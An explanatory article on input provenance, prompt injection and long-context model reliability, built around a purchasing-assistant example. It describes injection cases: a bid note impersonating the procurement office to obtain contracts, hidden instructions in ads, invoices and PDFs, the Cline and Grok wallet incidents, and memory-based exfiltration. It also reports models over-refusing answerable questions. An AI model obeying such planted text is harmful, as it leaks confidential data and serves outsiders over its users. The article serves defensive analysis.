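# Input provenance and control in long-context language model systems

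## What shares the window and where a policy can act

Input provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of text and how it reached a language model. Input control is the set of rules an organisation builds on that record to govern which texts the model may read, which of them may direct its work, and who may see its output. Both matter because a language model takes in the developer's rules, the user's request, a company's own files and a stranger's web page as a single sequence, and has no reliable way to tell from that sequence whose words carry authority.

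In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at once, or a few pages, so engineers had to choose what to include. Several current models accept a million or more, which raises the question of whether anyone still needs to choose. A harder question is how an organisation can enforce a policy about its inputs once they are all in the same context window.

### Tokens, the window and retrieval

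A token is the unit in which a model processes text, usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. The context window is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. Instructions, earlier conversation, files and search results all count towards it. The model produces its answer one token at a time, computing each from the tokens before it.

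Retrieval means selecting passages from a larger collection and giving the model only those. Usually, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and copies the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's into the window. Full loading means putting all the available material into the window. Either way, the material arrives as plain text. Retrieval reduces how much outside text the model reads, but a retrieved passage has the same standing as a loaded one.

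### The purchasing assistant

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department asks an assistant to compare three suppliers' bids. The assistant can search, read and send e-mail. Its material totals 600,000 tokens, or about 450,000 words.

| Material | Tokens | Authors | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules | 2,000 | The company | All employees |
| 40 internal contracts | 400,000 | The company and its existing suppliers | Purchasing staff for 30 of them, only the legal team for 10 |
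| 3 supplier bids | 120,000 | Three competing suppliers | Purchasing staff, but no rival bidder |
| E-mails and web price lists | 78,000 | Colleagues, suppliers and strangers | Depends on the item |

One of the bids contains a note signed with the name of the company's own procurement office, asking for the existing contracts to be attached to the reply. A human buyer would find this odd, because the buyer knows that the file came from a supplier and that the procurement office does not leave messages in suppliers' files. The assistant reads the same note, and the company's rules, which should determine how it handles the request, make up a third of one per cent of the text.

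### Why a role marker is only more text

Chat formats are meant to record where text came from by dividing the sequence into turns and giving each turn a role. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user role holds the request. Tool output is whatever a search, a file reader or another program returned. In the example, the company's rules would go into the system turn and the employee's question into the user turn, while most of the other 598,000 tokens would arrive as tool output.

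The software writes these roles into the sequence as tokens. What the model does with them depends on attention, the operation by which each position in the sequence draws on the others. For a token at position i, the model computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every token j up to that point a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

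where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens up to position i. The result at position i is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. No term in this formula stands for the author of token j. A role marker contributes a key and a value like any other token. Training can teach a model to give the marker a great deal of influence, and developers do train for that, but the influence is a learned tendency that competes with the rest of the text. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and five other institutions put it this way in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026): trusted and untrusted material form one stream of tokens, with no separation by source.

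Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of database code into a form, and the program pastes it into its own query and runs it. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining prompt injection* that engineers solved this with parameterisation, in which the program sends the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as code. A language model has no separate channel for data, because instructions and data are both language.

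Outsiders can also imitate the markers. Many chat formats reserve special tokens for them, and an application can strip those tokens from incoming text, but stripping every phrase that resembles a marker is much harder. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a planted prompt that included the word "system" in square brackets, and lists this imitation as one reason the model was so inclined to comply. The finding concerns models of 2023. The supplier's note claims authority in a similar way, by using a department's name in ordinary prose.

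### Direct and indirect prompt injection

An injected instruction is text placed in material the model reads to make the model obey the text's author instead of the user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation, typically to extract the developer's instructions or get around a content rule. According to Rijo, the security firm Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September.

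In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who takes no part in the conversation puts an instruction in a web page, e-mail or file that somebody else's assistant later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications built on GPT-4. They found that when Bing Chat's sidebar was open in the browser, instructions on the current page could steer the model even if the user could not see them. An attacker could also e-mail the text to an assistant or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short first instruction could make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

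One of the threats they describe is an assistant that reads an e-mail containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it out by e-mail, with no human involved. They also noticed that an attacker may not need to script the steps, because a model given only a goal can work them out itself. Both observations apply directly to the purchasing assistant. The note in the bid names no files or tools, but an assistant that accepted it would find the contracts on its own.

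### What is known of criminal use in 2026

Researchers have found thousands of injected instructions on the open web, and most have little to do with crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and adding results from two internet-scanning services. Site operators had placed four in five of the injections in the crawl on their own sites. The most common template is a command to ignore existing instructions and return random numbers. Others are meant to protect content from AI crawlers, expose bots or promote a business. Models seldom complied in the researchers' tests. Google's threat intelligence teams ran a similar scan and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and notices meant to keep AI agents away. They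 saw few attempts at data theft, all of them crude, but the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both scans began by matching known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, so they would have missed a polite request signed with the name of a procurement office. A crawl of public pages also doesn't reach e-mail or bid documents, where most of a company's exposure lies. The counts are therefore a poor guide to the risk in the example.

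Security companies have found attempts that are more plainly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 analysis from the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text aimed at AI systems that vet advertisements. The text imitates a change of system instructions and includes a claim that a compliance team has already validated the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a trick working on a deployed checker. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October Barracuda described an invoice e-mail with hidden text that instructed the summarising assistant to add an urgent task to change the vendor's payment details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's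 *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that used hidden instructions, but did not say how widespread it was.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that closed criminal forums also sell tools, from about $150 a month, that generate e-mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions. One sample PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains a command to send all spreadsheets to an outside address, almost the same as the note in the supplier's bid. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would always process the text as the sellers intend, and concedes that the vast majority of reporting on the technique still comes from research and speculation. That concession deserves some weight because Proofpoint sells e-mail security and has a commercial interest in the threat.

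Two incidents in 2026 had real consequences. The first involved Cline, a coding assistant. Its developers had set up a bot, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming reports on GitHub. By Cline's account, anyone could open a report, and the bot could run shell commands while analysing it. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor reportedly used this and a second weakness to obtain publishing credentials. On 17 February somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a security blog, gives about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline maintains that OpenClaw was not malicious and that no user data leaked.

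The second was a theft in May, when an attacker used a Morse code message on X to make two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the wallet service later said about 80 per cent of the money had been returned. The attacker wrote to the agents openly, so the case is closer to direct injection than to a planted document. None of these accounts documents a criminal who obtained a company's confidential files through a note in a bid. The parts of such an attack exist and are on sale, but the harm recorded so far has come from other methods.

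### Integrity and confidentiality

A policy about inputs has to address integrity (who may influence an output) separately from confidentiality (who may see the output or the information that went into it). The legal team's 10 contracts are reliable and secret, whereas a price list from the web is public and anyone could have written it. A source can also rank high on one and low on the other.

The purchasing assistant can fail on integrity or confidentiality alone. If a hidden line in a bid lifts its supplier to the top of the ranking, integrity has failed, even if no secret is disclosed. Confidentiality can fail without an attacker, as when the employee asks what the company paid last year and the answer quotes a contract that only the legal team may see. The note in the bid would combine both failures, since an outsider's influence would cause a disclosure.

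That combination has precedents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS application that let an instruction planted in a web page or document alter the application's stored memories of the user. The application then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text. Willison, cited by Rijo, calls the underlying conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The purchasing assistant meets all three conditions and would be of little use to the employee if it didn't.

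Knowing the true source of a text does not settle whether to obey it. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages with instructions for AI agents to provide the user's login name, the machine's public address, and the agent's own task and operating instructions. A developer who checked the connection found a valid certificate for the company's own domain, so the source was genuine, but no user had authorised the request. Alibaba Cloud called the messages a countermeasure against suspected abuse and promised to stop sending them as prompts.

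### Four points where a policy can act

Text passes through four places between being stored in a file and having an effect, and a company can apply its policy at any of them.

- Before the window, software decides which documents the model receives at all. This can guarantee that a document left out neither shapes the answer nor leaks through it, but it cannot make a document safe that the task requires, such as the bid with the note.
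- In the text of the prompt, the system can attach a trust label to each source, a mark that says how far the model may rely on it. This can guarantee that an accurate statement of origin stands beside the text, but not that the model acts on it.
- In the model's training, the developer can reward the model for ranking the company's rules above a supplier's words. This can make obedience to the note rarer across many cases, but it cannot guarantee the outcome of any single one.
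- At the action, a program outside the model checks each step, such as an e-mail with attachments, before it happens. This can guarantee that a forbidden step does not take place, provided that every step passes through the check and the rules are right, but it cannot guarantee that the supplier's text has not tilted the recommendation the employee reads.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes basing security on the last of these. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data, so it treats the model as an untrusted component however it was trained. The paper acknowledges that somebody must then turn "compare these bids" into exact rules about which files may go to whom, and that verifying that such rules match what the user meant remains an open research problem.

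## How reliably a model uses a very long input

A model may fail to use a contract clause or company rule even when it is in the context window. "Long context" covers three separate abilities: accepting a very long input, such as 600,000 tokens, without an error; finding a particular passage in it; and reasoning over many passages. The window size in a product specification measures only the first. Reasoning over many passages is the hardest, for example when a contract price depends on an annex that a later letter suspends.

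The leading models now accept inputs of similar length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens in February 2024, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI both offered the same by March 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released that month, all with context windows of about a million tokens. The purchasing assistant's material would fit in any of them.

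### How testers measure finding and reasoning

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, into a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Models now score almost perfectly, but Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that the question usually shares words with the needle, so a model can succeed by matching words. Word matching is enough to find a clause in a contract when an employee's question uses the contract's own term for it.

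NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the words that a question shares with the passage that answers it. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering it requires knowledge that the museum is in Helsinki. By Chroma's count, 72.4 per cent of NoLiMa's questions need such outside knowledge, so a low score may reflect a gap in knowledge as well as a poor search. The wording also differs in the purchasing example, where the employee asks about price rises and the contract uses the phrase "annual indexation of charges".

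In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the needles are nearly identical. The tester builds a long conversation in which the user repeatedly makes similar requests, then tells the model to return the answer to a specified one, such as the third. The version that developers now quote most has eight needles. Matching words doesn't help, because all eight match about equally well, so the model has to keep track of which is which. A similar difficulty arises when a model must find one supplier's payment clause among forty contracts written from the same template, because the clauses are almost the same.

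GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links. The input is a long list of links between points, and each point is named by a string of random-looking characters. The model must do a breadth-first search from one point, listing every point one step away, then every point two steps away, and so on. An early mistake leads to errors in the later steps. A longer input also contains a larger network, as Chroma notes, so a falling score could come from either the length or the harder problem.

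### Scores up to a million tokens

Most published scores by input length come from MRCR. The figures below for two OpenAI models are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026. Those for the two Claude models are from Anthropic's system card, the technical document issued with a model, as reported by All Things How. The Gemini figures are from Google's evaluation card, as reported by R&D World. The score for Meta's Muse Spark is from AnotherWrapper, a site that collects scores and prices (*Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*, 2026).

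| Model | MRCR v2 score, shorter input | MRCR v2 score, longest input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 tokens | 26.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% at 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |
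| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 98.1% at 512,000–1 million |

In 2024, by comparison, NVIDIA researchers found with their RULER benchmark that only about half of the models claiming 32,000 tokens or more still performed acceptably at 32,000. As late as autumn 2025, most models failed at a million tokens. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76 per cent for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure is slightly below the one in the table and probably comes from a different set-up. OpenAI's models improved as quickly. CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog, gives 36.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 74.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 on the longest inputs. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the standing problems of long context.

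There is reason to be cautious about OpenAI's MRCR results. The company published the dataset, ran its own models on it, reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort, and gave no long-context figures for its competitors. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because one covers inputs from 512,000 to a million tokens, which should be easier than a test at exactly a million. Tests of all the models by an independent laboratory, using one set-up, would be better evidence than another launch announcement.

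Progress has not been steady either. Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in coding, but its MRCR score at a million tokens fell by more than half. CodingFleet describes this as a deliberate trade for honesty. If so, the model may have lost some of those points by declining to guess, which a buyer would mind less than wrong answers. Either way, a company that used Opus 4.6 for long documents and accepted the upgrade would have ended up with a worse tool for that purpose. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the September scores for GPT-6 Astra may not carry over to it.

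A model's ability to find the right passage is also a poor guide to how well it reasons across passages. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports scores on GraphWalks, a test of following links, of 96.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 84.2 per cent for what is evidently Gemini 4 Argon (the newspaper prints "Gemini 4 Astra") and 71.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3 per cent or better on MRCR. The newspaper does not give the length of the inputs, so its figures cannot be used to compare the three models at 600,000 tokens. They are still a reason to test the assistant on amended contracts as well as on single clauses.

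### What Chroma varied

"Context rot" is the common name for the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. It is hard to measure because longer inputs usually bring harder tasks. In July 2025, Chroma tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by keeping the question and the needle the same and changing only the surrounding text. Chroma develops retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It tested 18 models at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

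Performance fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question, as measured by comparing the vectors of the two sentences. In short inputs, the better models found even the less similar needles. The difficulty of the question and needle cannot explain the decline, because models did worse on the same pair when only filler was added.

The researchers then added distractors, which are sentences similar to the needle that do not answer the question. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. The needle was a tip to write every week, and the distractors included advice from a professor and advice from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy far more than others. In one combination of texts, the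 same two of the four appeared most often in the wrong answers of various models.

When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one. In the purchasing department, an employee told that no price was found would check the contract file, but an employee given a price from the neighbouring contract would enter it in the comparison without checking.

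Surprisingly, all 18 models did better on average when the researchers randomly shuffled the haystack's sentences, making the text incoherent, than when they used the original essays and papers. The researchers offer no firm explanation. Contracts and bids are coherent documents, so a test that pads its input with shuffled sentences would probably overstate how well a model handles them.

Two further experiments were closer to ordinary work. In the first, Chroma used 306 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Each model answered each question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version. Letting the model reason before answering improved its answers with both versions, but a gap remained. The full histories contained distractors as well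 as filler, so the comparison shows the combined effect of all the irrelevant text, not of length alone.

The second was a copying task in which a model had to repeat a list of up to 10,000 words, all the same except for one. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and some models began to produce words that were not in it. Because the output grew with the input, the task is mainly relevant to jobs such as transcribing a long price schedule.

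Chroma released its code so that others could repeat the work on newer models. The 2026 MRCR scores show that the best models have become much better at telling near-identical passages apart, which is close to the distractor problem. But the scores can't replace a repeat of Chroma's work, because they don't measure how well a model finds a needle that is worded differently from the question, or whether coherent text still makes the search harder.

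### Position, distractors and diluted attention

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that models of the time answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in between. People still cite this finding when they advise putting important material first or last. However, Chroma saw no notable difference between the 11 positions in its needle test. In its copying task, models placed the odd word correctly more often when it came early. Position alone can therefore affect performance, but the effect depends on the model and the task. It would be unwise to rely on the beginning of the window as a safe place for the company's rules.

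The evidence on distractors is firmer, because Chroma added them without changing the needle or the question. This matters for input control because an outsider can also add distractors. For example, a bid that restates the terms of last year's contract with one figure changed is the sort of passage that misled the tested models. A filter that looks for injected instructions would have nothing to detect, since the bid contains none.

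Dilution of attention is the most intuitive explanation and the least well tested. It follows from the attention formula, in which the weights of all tokens add up to one. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of s (the quantity qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) and that all the others in an input of n tokens have a score of zero. The relevant token then receives the weight

a = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

If s is about 7.6, the token gets half of the attention in an input of 2,000 tokens but only 0.33 per cent in an input of 600,000. It would need a score of 13.3 to keep its half in the longer input.

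A real model performs many such operations in many layers, and training can teach it to score relevant tokens further above the others, so the calculation describes a difficulty that developers have to overcome. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores suggest that they can, at least on that task. Chroma's experiment also suggests that dilution is not the complete explanation, because shuffling the texts improved the results while hardly changing the number of competing tokens.

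Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave small models a list of keys and values and varied only the position of the wanted pair and the format. Replacing the hyphens in the keys and values with ampersands cut the average accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, from 81.0 to 10.2 per cent. In two other models, the format that spread last-layer attention more evenly across the input also gave better accuracy.

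They then used this pattern to choose a format automatically, which raised accuracy in every model they tested on questions with one relevant document and nine irrelevant ones. This result is suggestive, but changing the format alters both the tokens and the attention they receive, so the experiment doesn't isolate attention as the cause. An attempt to trace the effect to how often tokens occurred in the training data found no clear relationship. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and most of the inputs were short. It is unknown whether an ampersand would make a frontier model less accurate at 600,000 tokens, but the result is a good reason to convert all 40 contracts to one format and test that format before relying on it.

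### Finding five clauses at once

Suppose that comparing the bids with current terms requires five clauses from five existing contracts, and that the model finds each clause with a probability of 0.95. If the five searches are independent, the probability of finding all five is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 23 in every 100 comparisons would lack at least one clause, and 20 of those 23 would lack exactly one, which is easy to overlook. If the employee wanted one clause from each of the 40 contracts, the chance of getting all 40 would drop to 13 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of a complete set would require a success rate per clause of about 99 per cent for five clauses and about 99.9 per cent for 40.

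No published benchmark provides the 0.95 figure. An MRCR score measures performance on single requests in artificial conversations, and a company's contracts may be easier or harder. The company has to estimate the figure itself by asking the model for clauses whose location its staff already know.

Independence is also an assumption, and it often fails. The five searches take place in the same input, so whatever makes that input difficult affects all of them. If nine runs in ten go perfectly and in the tenth the model finds each clause only half the time, the average per clause is still 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all five rises to 90 per cent. Failures are rarer than they would be under independence, but they are worse, because a bad run typically misses two or three clauses. Whatever the pattern of dependence, the chance of finding all five must lie between 75 and 95 per cent.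 It can't exceed the rate for a single clause, and the chance of missing at least one can't exceed the sum of the five 5 per cent failure rates, which is 25 per cent.

The lower end of that range is possible when finding one clause makes finding another less likely, for example if a model stops searching once it has a few plausible clauses. But clauses can also depend on each other. If the third clause can be located only through a definition in the second, a model that misses the second will also miss the third, so the third can't be assigned a 0.95 chance of being found without accounting for the second.

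Asking twice also helps less when errors are dependent. If errors were independent, a second run would reduce the chance of missing a given clause from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the two runs together would find all five clauses almost 99 per cent of the time. But if the model missed the right payment clause because the next contract had a nearly identical one, it will probably miss it again. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because Chroma found that the same distractors misled models from different developers. A second run is a better check if it changes whatever caused the error, for instance by giving the model one contract at a time.

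## Loading everything or retrieving: accuracy, cost and a way to choose

If a model makes more mistakes as its input grows, a company can try using retrieval to automatically select less text for it to read. But the search can miss a clause, and the model can't use a clause that isn't in its context window. The company has to decide whether it would rather risk the model overlooking a clause in a long input or the search failing to retrieve it, and how much it will pay to avoid these omissions.

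### How a retrieval pipeline works, and where evidence drops out

Suppose the employee asks how the three bids compare with current contract terms on price increases. The pipeline has already split the assistant's 600,000 tokens of documents into about 1,200 passages of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. Splitting can separate a clause from the definition it depends on, or a price table from the supplier's name on the first page. The overlap helps only when the two parts are close together.

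An embedding model, usually a small one trained for the purpose, computes a vector for each passage, and the system stores the vectors in an index. Many systems add a keyword index such as BM25, which favours passages containing the question's rarer words. In *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, a review of such systems, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that vectors capture causes and hierarchies poorly. A clause that allows price rises and one that forbids them may have similar vectors, because both are about price rises. A scanned annex that converts badly to text may never get a useful vector.

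To rank the passages, the system compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. This formula scores each passage on its own, so it doesn't favour sets of passages that answer the question together. A budget of 8,000 tokens also fits only 13 passages of 600 tokens, so if the employee wants one clause from each of the 40 contracts, at least 27 will be missing however good the ranking is. Some pipelines collect a hundred or more candidates with a fast search and re-rank them with a slower model, which improves the selection but can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

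The system then places the chosen passages in the window, often in order of similarity, which can put an amendment before the clause it amends. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, measured the effect of passage order on multiple-choice questions about documents averaging 184,000 tokens. Given 30,000 tokens of passages, GPT-4o answered 87.8 per cent of the questions correctly when the passages were in order of similarity and 93.1 per cent when they were in their original order. Any company with a retrieval pipeline can make that change at almost no cost.

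In the last step, the model reads the passages and answers. It can still overlook a passage or fill a gap with something it learned in training.

### The comparisons of 2024

*Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (Lee, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced LOFT, a benchmark of 35 datasets with versions of up to a million tokens. The researchers put whole collections into the context windows of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and compared them with specialised systems on the same collections. In question answering at 128,000 tokens, Gemini averaged 0.53 and the retrieval system 0.52.

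Although the overall scores were nearly tied, they differed by type of question. Gemini was ahead on MuSiQue, where one fact leads to the next (0.55 against 0.45), and behind on QAMPARI, where a question has several answers and the system must find them all (0.44 against 0.55). On database questions, which require filtering and combining table rows, it scored 0.38 against 0.65 for the specialised system. The models also got worse at picking out the right documents as the collections grew towards a million tokens.

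Another study from 2024, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, found a much clearer advantage for full loading. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 49.7 across nine datasets with full loading and 37.3 with retrieval. GPT-4o averaged 48.7 and 32.6. When the researchers examined the questions that retrieval could not answer, they found four typical causes:

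- The question needs several steps, and the search for the second step depends on the result of the first.
- The question is too general to search for, such as what a group thinks about something.
- The question is long and complicated.
- The answer is only implicit, so that a reader has to understand the whole text to see it.

The gap is probably due as much to how retrieval was set up as to retrieval itself. The system gave the model only five passages of 300 words. On the multiple-choice questions of ∞Bench, one of the nine datasets, GPT-4o scored 41 per cent with those five passages. Laitenberger and colleagues reached 93.1 per cent on the same questions with 30,000 retrieved tokens. They used a later version of GPT-4o, a different search model and different instructions, so the amount of text doesn't explain the whole difference. But the 2024 researchers also found that full loading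 and retrieval gave similar results once the model received more than about 50 passages. A company that tries retrieval with five passages, gets poor results and switches to full loading may have skipped the better and cheaper option of retrieving more passages.

### Why the result depends on the question

In *LaRA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They wrote example questions about novels, financial reports and academic papers, had GPT-4o generate more of the same kind, and checked samples by hand. They then tested 11 models on the resulting 2,326 cases. Retrieval supplied five 600-token passages. The table shows average accuracy with full loading minus average accuracy with retrieval, in percentage points.

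| Task | Documents of about 32,000 tokens | Documents of about 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | +0.1 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning or calculating | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparing two parts of the text | +15.2 | +14.3 |
| Declining to answer when the text has no answer | −10.4 | −22.4 |
| All tasks | +2.4 | −3.7 |

Mistral-Nemo-12B accounts for nearly all of the apparent reversal in the bottom row, where retrieval overtakes full loading as documents get longer. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 15 per cent with full loading and 53 per cent with retrieval. Without this model, the average difference would be about a quarter of a point. The three strongest models at that length, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all scored seven to ten points higher overall with full loading, and GPT-4o and Claude scored about nine points higher with it on the reasoning questions.

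The comparison questions were the hardest for retrieval. Some described one side of the comparison in detail and barely mentioned the other, so the search found only the first. Others were too abstract to resemble any passage. For example, an employee might ask which bid carries the least risk, but bidders don't label the relevant clauses as evidence of low risk. The five-passage limit must have hurt retrieval here too. One of the larger models tested, Qwen-2.5-72B, kept improving as it received more passages.

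Retrieval did better when the right response was to say that the document contains no answer. GPT-4o got 67 per cent of these questions right with retrieval and 56 per cent with full loading. Li and colleagues attribute this to the amount of irrelevant text in a full document. In the purchasing example, if one bid has no warranty clause, full loading still gives the model warranty clauses from other bids and dozens of contracts, and it might mistake one of these for the missing clause.

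However, a system can also do well on unanswerable questions by refusing too often. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found that models with retrieval refused 24 to 40 per cent of answerable questions, compared with 13 to 18 per cent under full loading. On a test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, this tendency to refuse earned credit on the unanswerable ones and made the methods look equal. A buyer should therefore count wrong refusals and invented answers separately.

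### Evidence that was available and evidence the model used

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, either the search missed the evidence or the model failed to use it. Banerjee and colleagues told these failures apart by numbering the input lines and requiring the model to cite the lines supporting its answer.

Their first test used questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. When the search returned ten passages, it found at least one needed fact for 82 per cent of the questions but every needed fact for only 19 per cent. The success rate falls for the same reason as it does when five clauses must be found at once. In a pilot of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60 per cent correctly with retrieval and 86 per cent with full loading. But the researchers had put every needed article plus 20 others in the full-loading input, while the search had to cover all 609.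 They warn that the gap shows the difficulty of searching a large collection and is not a fair comparison of the methods.

A second test was fairer, because both methods worked from the same 11 academic papers. The questions referred to a paper by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. All five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with full loading, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the smallest gap amounts to about two questions. The result is more convincing because three open-weight models tested on 200 questions showed gaps of 0.07 to 0.24.

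The purchasing example shows why. An employee asks about a supplier by name, but the clause on page 14 uses only the term "the Supplier". Once the pipeline has cut out the clause, neither the search nor the model can match it to a supplier. When the researchers put each paper's title and abstract back around the retrieved paragraphs and marked the gaps between them, four of the five models improved. Keeping a record of where each passage came from therefore improves accuracy as well as control.

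Models did not always cite relevant evidence that was in the window. In a test with two relevant sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one in 65 per cent of cases and the second in 21 per cent, while GPT-5 cited both more than 95 per cent of the time. Asking for line numbers also made the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models 9 to 19 percentage points more accurate on a version of the NoLiMa test with inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, though it did not help the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The employee can also check the citations. The study did not include rewriting the question or combining vector search with keywords, so a well-built pipeline might find the complete evidence more often than 19 per cent of the time.

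### Few comparisons reach 600,000 tokens

LaRA stops at 128,000 tokens, and the full inputs in the news test of Banerjee and colleagues were about half as long. The ∞Bench documents in the 2024 study average a little under 200,000 tokens. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) covers 20 models and goes up to 2 million tokens where a model allowed it, but it varied the amount of retrieved text and did not compare retrieval with full loading. LOFT made that comparison at a million tokens, with models from 2024.

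Benchmarks of 128,000 tokens made sense when most context windows were no longer than that, but a buyer with a current million-token model has to extrapolate from their results. Newer models are far better at finding passages in long inputs, which favours full loading. However, the purchasing assistant's material is nearly five times as long as LaRA's longest documents, which favours retrieval. The published figures don't show which effect matters more, so the company would have to run both methods on its own contracts.

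### The case for full loading

Pair, which builds AI tools for Singapore's public service, chose full loading for its chat assistant. Its *Beyond RAG*, an undated article from the period when GPT-4's window had grown to 128,000 tokens, defends that choice mainly by pointing to the upkeep retrieval requires. Retrieval works well when engineers tune the splitting, indexing and ranking to a particular collection, as Pair did for Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. A chat assistant receives whatever its users upload, so engineers can't tune retrieval for it, and an untuned pipeline misses connections.

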